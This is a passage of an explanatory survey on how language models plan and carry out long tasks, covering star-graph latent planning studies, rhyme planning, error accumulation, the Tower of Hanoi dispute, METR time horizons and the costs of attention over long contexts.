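Everyday planning also often combines many constraints. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks of more than 30 types, such as staff rotas, travel routes and emergency response, and reports that even the strongest models tested solved only a limited share. The tasks are difficult partly by design, because the program that generates them produces a harder version whenever a model solves one completely. A low score is therefore better evidence of the limits of current models than of how often they fail at ordinary requests.

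### Robot tasks and GPT-6 Astra

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, could control simulated robots. The model first studied demonstrations and then controlled the robots with up to ten times the usual number of steps. It succeeded in 81.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, a test of handling objects on a table, and came close to the maximum score on some other benchmarks. It had more difficulty keeping track of its progress over many subtasks. In a separate test of household tasks, it could overlook changes it had made itself, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

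*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a shorter task. GPT-6 Astra had to open the top drawer and put a bowl inside. It correctly identified the goal and the actions needed, but took too little account of how one movement would restrict the next. Such failures are not directly comparable with those on PDDL tasks, because the effects of a robot's actions depend on exact positions and forces that the prompt doesn't list and the model has to estimate from camera images.

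## Planning ahead without writing it down

In the comparison with planning software, the best models could write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a plan. Models are much weaker at latent planning, which happens inside a forward pass with no reasoning written out.

### Fixed depth per token

A forward pass goes through the layers in order, so each layer's result is available only to later layers. A layer can do many computations in parallel, but that doesn't help when each step depends on the one before. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it has to produce a token. Writing a token lifts this limit, because the next forward pass can use that token from the first layer onward.

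Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights and a text of T tokens, the chain has at most

11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

operations. If the text grows from 1,024 tokens to 131,072, the bound rises only from 11,522 to 11,662, so a longer prompt adds almost no depth. One planning step may take many such operations, so the figure is no estimate of how many moves ahead the model can plan. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the research organisation Redwood Research, uses a related measure and reports that it closely follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly over recent years.

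### The star-graph task

To measure latent planning, researchers need a task in which they can set the number of dependent steps and rule out shortcuts. Many use star graphs, in which several paths of equal length lead away from one source. Suppose the prompt lists these connections in random order:

c–d, b–target, source–a, d–e, a–b, source–c

The model must name the first node on the path from the source to the target. It can choose a or c, and nothing near the source distinguishes them. But the target is connected to b, b to a, and a to the source, so the answer is a. The other path runs through c and d to a dead end at e. Tracing back from the target takes three steps, each of which depends on the one before. In the experiments the nodes have random numbers as names, so a model can't memorise the answers. With k branches, a model that guesses among the source's neighbours is right 1/k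 of the time.

### Why next-token training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained several networks to write the whole path from the source to the target in a graph. One was a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and another used Mamba, a different architecture. The networks learned up to 200,000 training examples perfectly but did no better than guessing on new graphs of the same shape.

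Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way next-token training presents the answer. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written something else. Given the correct a, the model can find b by looking up the one connection that leads onwards from a, and it can find the later nodes the same way. Only the first node requires looking ahead, and once the model has learned this shortcut, that node is all it has left to learn from.

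A multi-step method is hard to learn from a single right-or-wrong signal at the end. Suppose the method has five steps, each of which could be any of ten simple operations, and only the correct combination gives the right node. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one gets no credit.

To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan put a random neighbour of the source at the start of the answer and let the model continue. In nearly all settings, the model followed that branch to the end, whether or not it led to the target. They then reversed the answers, so the model had to write the path from the target back to the source. Each node on that path has only one connection leading back towards the source. Even networks trained from scratch learned the task in this form, so the architecture could handle it.

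*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) supports this account. Models trained to predict only the next token again stayed at 50% on star graphs, while models trained to predict several future tokens at once succeeded. Next-token training began to work on trees that branch at every node, where the previous node no longer determines the next one.

### Twenty steps in six layers

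Saparov, Kim and He (2024) got a much better result from a tiny six-layer network in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The network only had to name the next node, and it trained on 883 million examples in which look-aheads of every length up to 20 steps were equally common. It was almost perfect on new graphs at all of these lengths.

Six layers can cover 20 steps because the network merges paths instead of following them one connection at a time. In the example, it can combine "a leads to b" with "b leads to the target" to get "a leads to the target". It does this for all nodes at once, so the distance covered can double with each round of merging. After r rounds, it can reach nodes up to 2^r connections away, so five rounds are enough for 32 connections. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network in which each additional layer doubles the reach, but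 only to determine whether the target is within a given distance, and finding the shortest route requires more than this.

In practice, a network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 steps could also manage 13 and 14, but no more. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and adding weights didn't make the task easier to learn. Letting the network search in written steps did make it easier, but the network still had difficulty with larger graphs.

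### Discovering a method and carrying it out

One study found complete failure and the other near-perfect success at 20 steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) explain the difference by distinguishing between discovering a method and executing it. Saparov and colleagues' training examples included short paths, so a network could learn the basic step from those and repeat it on longer ones. Xu and colleagues removed this aid by training each model on paths of a single length. They also asked only for the first node, so the model couldn't use the trick that Bachmann and Nagarajan had found.

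The table shows the largest number of steps at which each model did detectably better than guessing.

| Model | Preparation | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 8 layers | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Instructions only | 5 |
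| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The threshold is low, so GPT-5.4 did not solve seven-step graphs reliably. Even with six steps and only two branches, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other figures for GPT-5.4 may understate what training could achieve, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders fine-tune that model.

Too few layers cannot explain the ceiling, because the small network still failed at four steps when Xu and colleagues gave it 16 or 32 layers. GPT-4o learned five-step graphs almost perfectly with two, three, five and ten branches, but did no better than guessing with four. A model that can handle ten branches should have the capacity for four, so whether a model learns the method in training probably depends partly on luck.

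Once a model had found the method, it could use it on longer paths. Models trained on five-step graphs did better than guessing on graphs with up to eight steps, although models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. When the five-step models failed on longer paths, they often named a later node on the correct branch, such as b instead of a. For Qwen2.5 7B, such answers made up 95% of the errors. The model had started tracing back from the target but stopped too early.

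Writing out the steps removed most of the difficulty. When the training examples included the path back from the target, the Qwen models learned to solve graphs with 20 steps, the most that Xu and colleagues tried, after about 20 updates to their weights. The small network was less reliable and failed completely on some graphs with many branches. Xu and colleagues then removed the written steps from its training examples one at a time, much as Bai and colleagues had done for multiplication. Afterward, the small network could solve six-step graphs with two branches without writing anything. That was twice as many steps as it had learned to solve on its own.

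Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that models with a richer training signal carried out 15 to 18 unwritten steps on the same kind of graph, and up to 31 in some settings. So although models got only as far as five steps when they had to find the method from final answers alone, networks of this kind can carry out many more.

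The reconciliation is plausible, but the studies differ in more than the mixture of path lengths. Saparov and colleagues used thousands of times as many training examples as Xu and colleagues used for their small network. At each position, Saparov and colleagues' network could also use the whole input, while an ordinary language model uses only what comes before. Xu and colleagues used only 100 training examples for GPT-4o because of the cost, and they acknowledge that more data might raise the ceiling.

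### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show latent planning in ordinary writing. They examined the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic released in 2024, as it completed a rhyming couplet. After the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

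Lindsey and colleagues found internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considers possible rhymes before it starts the line, rather than only at the end. They then changed this activity to test whether it affected the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model reworded the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". When they added activity for an unrelated word, the model often rebuilt the line around that word. One poem began with a moon casting its "gentle light", and the model originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. Across 25 poems, the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases.

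The change in the middle of the line is the better evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning: an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and must also shape the words before it. The simplest example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" and not "a", the model must already have selected "accountant". Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest produced "an" reliably. Suppressing its activity for the planned word made "an" less likely.

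The same Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early in a couplet but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap in other open models. In the larger ones, a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, could predict the rhyme word from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did. When these two models needed the rhyme, they apparently went back to the last word of the first line instead of using the information the probe had found at the line break.

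Even when models plan a rhyme, they don't look far ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to the end of one line, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Planning across those eight tokens takes fewer than eight dependent steps, because the model only has to get from a sound to a word and from the word to a phrase that leads up to it. The rhyme results are therefore compatible with the low limits found on star graphs.

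### What the limit means for reasoning models

The limit applies only to the part of a plan that the model doesn't write down. A reasoning model can spread a planning step over many forward passes, one for each token it writes. It can also recover from a bad choice by writing that a branch is a dead end and trying another. The limit matters more when a user turns reasoning off or asks for an immediate answer.

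Star graphs may also be a poor guide to other unwritten reasoning. Their branches are deliberately identical, whereas real tasks usually contain clues about what to do first. If a package and a truck are both in Paris, loading the package is an obvious first move, and a model may have seen many similar deliveries in training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such clues might help models partly get around the difficulty of discovering a method.

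Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested models on 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, without letting them write out their reasoning. For each model, they estimated how long a person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The researchers attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Some of the questions test recall, and another model estimated some of the human times, so three minutes is only a rough measure of unwritten reasoning.

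GPT-6 Astra has since done much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test. It improved clearly on tasks made up of dependent steps, including chains of look-ups, which resemble tracing a path back through a star graph. There is no published star-graph result for GPT-6 Astra, but the strongest models may already be able to go well beyond the seven steps that GPT-5.4 managed.

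## Carrying out long sequences of steps

A model can make a correct plan and still get the wrong result by carrying it out incorrectly. This may explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures on the long lift tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A sensible plan is to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose. The agent can fail because its plan leaves out the baggage allowance, or because it follows a good plan but mixes up two prices. The user gets the wrong flight either way, so the result alone doesn't show whether the planning or the execution failed.

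### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, and a single error spoils the task. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting t steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself t times, or p^t. The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen level s:

p^H = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and so

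H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table shows the result for three levels of reliability.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the horizon at 50% is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% lets a model manage twice as many steps, though on a test of single steps it would look as if progress were running out. This apparent slowdown is the "illusion" in Sinha and colleagues' title. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun had used similar assumptions to argue that models which write one token after another are bound to go wrong in long outputs.

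The formula rests on two assumptions, and both often fail. One is that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an early error can make later ones more likely. The other is that the model never corrects a mistake. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the faulty line. If a check catches and repairs a share c of the errors, the accuracy per step rises from p to

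p + (1 − p) · c

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and notices and corrects 90% of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%. The number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success then rises from 69 to 693, although it makes mistakes at the same rate as before. How far an agent gets can therefore depend as much on noticing errors as on avoiding them.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

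Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure execution alone, with no need for planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives the plan as one or more of these words, and only has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) follow, the total is −39.

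In the first test, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights received one word per turn and were told to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were constant, getting through 15 steps without an error half the time would take about 95.5% accuracy per step, so the near-perfect start was a poor guide to later accuracy. Larger models went considerably more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

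When the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, the models stayed almost perfect over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The main difficulty was therefore keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

### How a model's own errors lead to more errors

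Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, possibly because the text in the context window was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length has some effect of its own. Their accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this the self-conditioning effect. A plausible cause is that models learn to continue patterns in text.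 Solved examples in a prompt help for this reason, and a history full of wrong totals may likewise lead a model to produce more wrong totals.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or the models may have benefited because the software deletes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct. Asking for a chain of thought wasn't enough, because Gemma 3 models that reasoned only on request still got worse after a history with errors.

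Other remedies helped less. Telling the Gemma models to recheck the earlier total before continuing improved their results early on, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked well, but a running sum is unusual because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent repairing a program, by contrast, needs a record of the fixes it has already tried.

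Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning also matters outside the laboratory. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are weaker evidence than the experiment with rewritten histories, because an agent may repeat a mistake when it lacks a better approach.

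### How many steps in one answer

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could handle while being right at least 80% of the time. None of the large models could handle more than six without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, handled more than 100. The limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5.

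These figures use a threshold of 80%, so they are not comparable with the 15 turns above, which used 50%. If GPT-5's accuracy was constant, 2,176 steps at the 80% threshold implies about one error in 10,000 steps. The exact numbers are uncertain because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 runs for each leading model. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

The order of the numbers in a sum doesn't matter, so a network could in principle learn to add them all in parallel within a single forward pass, which also limits what the test can establish. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 tables of numbers, where each multiplication generally has to build on the result of the one before. No model could multiply even two of these tables without reasoning, but the models again got much further with it.

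### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The distinction between planning and execution helps clarify a dispute that began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could increase gradually. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one peg to another using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one.

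To move n disks, a player moves the upper n − 1 disks out of the way, then the largest disk, and then the n − 1 disks back on top of it. The number of moves M(n) is therefore 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2^n − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size, reached by about ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving them the method in the prompt did not help. As the puzzles approached the size where the models failed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models have fundamental limits in general reasoning.

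The formula predicts a sudden collapse even if a model reasons just as well on large puzzles as on small ones. The table shows the probability of an error-free solution at three constant levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
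| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they made errors in execution. The models evidently knew the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before going wrong. Supplying the method made no difference, which fits this explanation, since it would do little to help a model that already knew the method but made mistakes applying it.

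Critics of the Apple study raised two other objections. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that a full solution for the largest towers exceeds the models' output limit. At roughly ten tokens per move, fifteen disks take more than 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. This is correct, but it cannot explain the failures at ten disks, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. Lawsen also reported that models could write a short program that prints the whole solution for fifteen disks. That shows they could produce the correct method, but not that they could carry out the moves themselves, because the computer running the program generates the moves.

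The other objection concerns a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the Apple researchers' scores for those cases, which counted the models' answers as failures, are invalid. But the models had already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes only 11 moves.

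That smaller failure is the strongest part of the Apple study. On the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made around 100 correct moves before its first error. In the river puzzle with three pairs, it went wrong after about four moves. Errors that build up slowly cannot account for this, so here the model probably failed to find a plan. A constant error rate also doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi results perfectly. A first error around move 100 suggests an accuracy of about 99% per move, which would give a 73% success rate on five disks, but the model solved those almost every time. Its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger tower. The formula also doesn't explain the tendency to write less reasoning on harder puzzles.

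The conclusion about fundamental limits has held up less well. GPT-5, which still produces one token at a time, wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the comparison with planning software at least two months after the Apple study appeared.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

Steps are easy to count in a puzzle but not in a programmer's work, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced this approach, gives a reason similar to Sinha and colleagues' argument: agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

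The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. If t is the human time for a task, METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the agent's time horizon. With h at two hours and β at 1, the agent would be expected to complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

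The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was thus unable to do some of these tasks and unreliable on others.

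The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project might need far less time. METR also excludes tasks that someone could divide up. A thousand one-hour problems that can be solved independently count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that standard, adding 2,176 numbers isn't a long task.

### Why the old tasks no longer measure the best models

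From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Their horizons then began to exceed what the test could measure reliably. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

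The reason is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the range of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on a few results on the longest tasks. METR also had to guess the human time more often for those tasks. "At least 16 hours" is therefore more a sign that the model solved nearly all the available tasks than a measurement of its limit.

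Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined the scale by recalculating the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

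*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human times. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. An error that affects all tasks alike changes the height of the trend but not its slope, so the evidence for rapid growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon in hours.

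### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR responded in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about one working week, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, however, because few people can be hired to spend weeks on a test.

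The update also includes tasks whose answers no program can check, and models did much worse on these. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models are therefore improving, but there are still too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast.

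One explanation is that training by reinforcement learning needs a signal that an attempt succeeded, and programs and calculations provide it automatically. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to work that is harder to check.

Models also struggled in tests of ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, fell below the standard the organisation expects of an employee. On ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark of everyday tasks, the best model completed 62.5% of them.

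The largest published gap comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam, an author and investor, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal tasks. At a success rate of 80%, the horizon on these tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

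These ratios come from an indirect comparison. METR had not measured the models, so Naam inferred their horizons from Epoch AI's index. The 80% threshold also affects the result. If a quarter of the tasks employees give a model are impossible or omit information it needs, no model can reach 80% on them, and the measured horizon will be short however capable the model is. OpenAI does report that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, so there is a gap, but its size is uncertain.

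### A program rewritten in eleven days

Despite these modest results, language models have had some very large successes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

Claude could do this only because its mistakes could be found and repaired. Even at 99.99% accuracy per line, a text of 535,000 lines would contain about 54 errors, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a billion trillion. The compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many faulty lines and reports where they are. The old version defines what the new one should do, so the same tests can run on both, and any difference points to a mistake. An engineer can also step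 in when the agents get stuck or repeat themselves.

A translation can also be divided easily, because agents can work on many files separately and an error in one needn't affect how an agent handles the next. Much of the rewrite may therefore have consisted of many tasks of moderate length, which METR would not count as one long task. The remaining difficulty is making the parts work together, and agents can use the tests to check that too.

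A half-hour office task can lack all of this. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize last quarter's sales for a client. The agent needs information on which figures are final, what the client already knows and which bad news the company has yet to announce. If it picks the wrong version of a spreadsheet, no error message appears, and every later step builds on the wrong numbers. In the formula, the agent's accuracy per step may be as high as it was in the rewrite, but the share of errors it catches is close to zero.

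## The context window: what it costs and how well it is used

An agent that works for hours fills its context window with everything it reads and writes, including tool outputs. By step 500, a requirement the user stated at step 3 may be hundreds of thousands of tokens back. Whether the requirement still affects the agent's work depends on how much text the model accepts and how well it uses that text. Both depend on attention, the operation that lets each position in a text use information from earlier positions.

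### How attention works

In every layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what information would help at this position, the key represents what information the token has to offer, and the value is that information. To process token t, the model compares its query q_t with the key k_j of every token up to and including t, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

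w_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The result is the average of the values, with these weights:

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} w_tj · v_j

In the sentence "The parcel left the van when Anna moved it", the comparison at "it" (already divided by √d) might give 4 for "parcel", 2 for "van" and 1 for "Anna". If the other words are ignored, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so "parcel" gets 84% of the weight, "van" 11% and "Anna" 4%. The list for "it" now contains mostly information about the parcel. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each.

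### Why long texts are expensive

The first token makes one comparison, the second two, and so on, so a text of n tokens requires

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

comparisons per head. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and two million for 2,000. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number. At 131,072 tokens, the most that Llama 3.1 70B accepts, it comes to 8.6 billion per head, or 44 trillion in the whole network.

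With short prompts, attention accounts for only a small part of the computation. Llama's 70 billion weights require about 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Attention adds four operations for each of 128 numbers in each of 64 heads in each of 80 layers, or about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. It becomes the larger part of the work when a token has more than about 53,000 others before it.

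The other cost is storage. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them every time would be wasteful, so the server keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups of eight heads share their keys and values, so a layer stores only 8 sets of them. Each key and each value has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. One token therefore takes

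2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 MB, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A full context of 131,072 tokens takes 43 GB. Without the sharing it would take 344 GB. The weights occupy about 140 GB whatever the number of users, but each user's conversation needs its own cache, so four full conversations take more memory than the model itself.

Long prompts can also cost users more per token. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry on OpenAI's November 2026 model, input costs $8 per million tokens, but the price doubles for the whole request if it has more than 272,000 input tokens. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs about $2.20, and one of 300,000 costs $4.80.

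### Cheaper attention and what it gives up

One way to reduce computation and memory use is to limit most layers to recent tokens. If a layer compares each token with only the last 1,024, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the server can discard older keys and values for that layer. Google's open Gemma 4 models mostly use five such local layers for every layer that covers the whole text. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* reports that sharing the cache between layers and using the same numbers as both keys and values shrinks the storage for the full layers by up to 37.5%. However, a local layer has no direct access to a sentence 100,000 tokens back, so information from that sentence has to come through the few full layers or pass from one stretch of text to the next.

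Linear attention goes further and compresses all the preceding text into a store of fixed size. The computation per token no longer rises with the length of the text, but the store cannot keep every detail as the text grows.

Sparse attention keeps a record of the whole text but uses only a selected part of it for each answer. *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The system splits the context into documents and processes each one separately. For 100 million tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 50 billion comparisons per head, instead of 5 quadrillion for the text as a whole. The system then averages the keys and values of every 64 tokens. It compares each question with a second set of averaged keys, trained for searching, and picks the 16 most relevant documents. Attention covers only those documents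 and the question. Chen and colleagues estimate that the compressed store for 100 million tokens takes 169 GB. Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, would need 33,000 GB at its usual rate.

Averaging over 64 tokens preserves a passage's topic better than it preserves a date or a price. Chen and colleagues' system gets around this by fetching the original text of the documents it has chosen. When the researchers turned that step off in an earlier version of the system, its average score on four sets of questions fell from 3.69 to 2.33 out of 5. The compressed store evidently keeps enough detail to find the right document, but often too little to answer the question.

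### Accepted length and effective length

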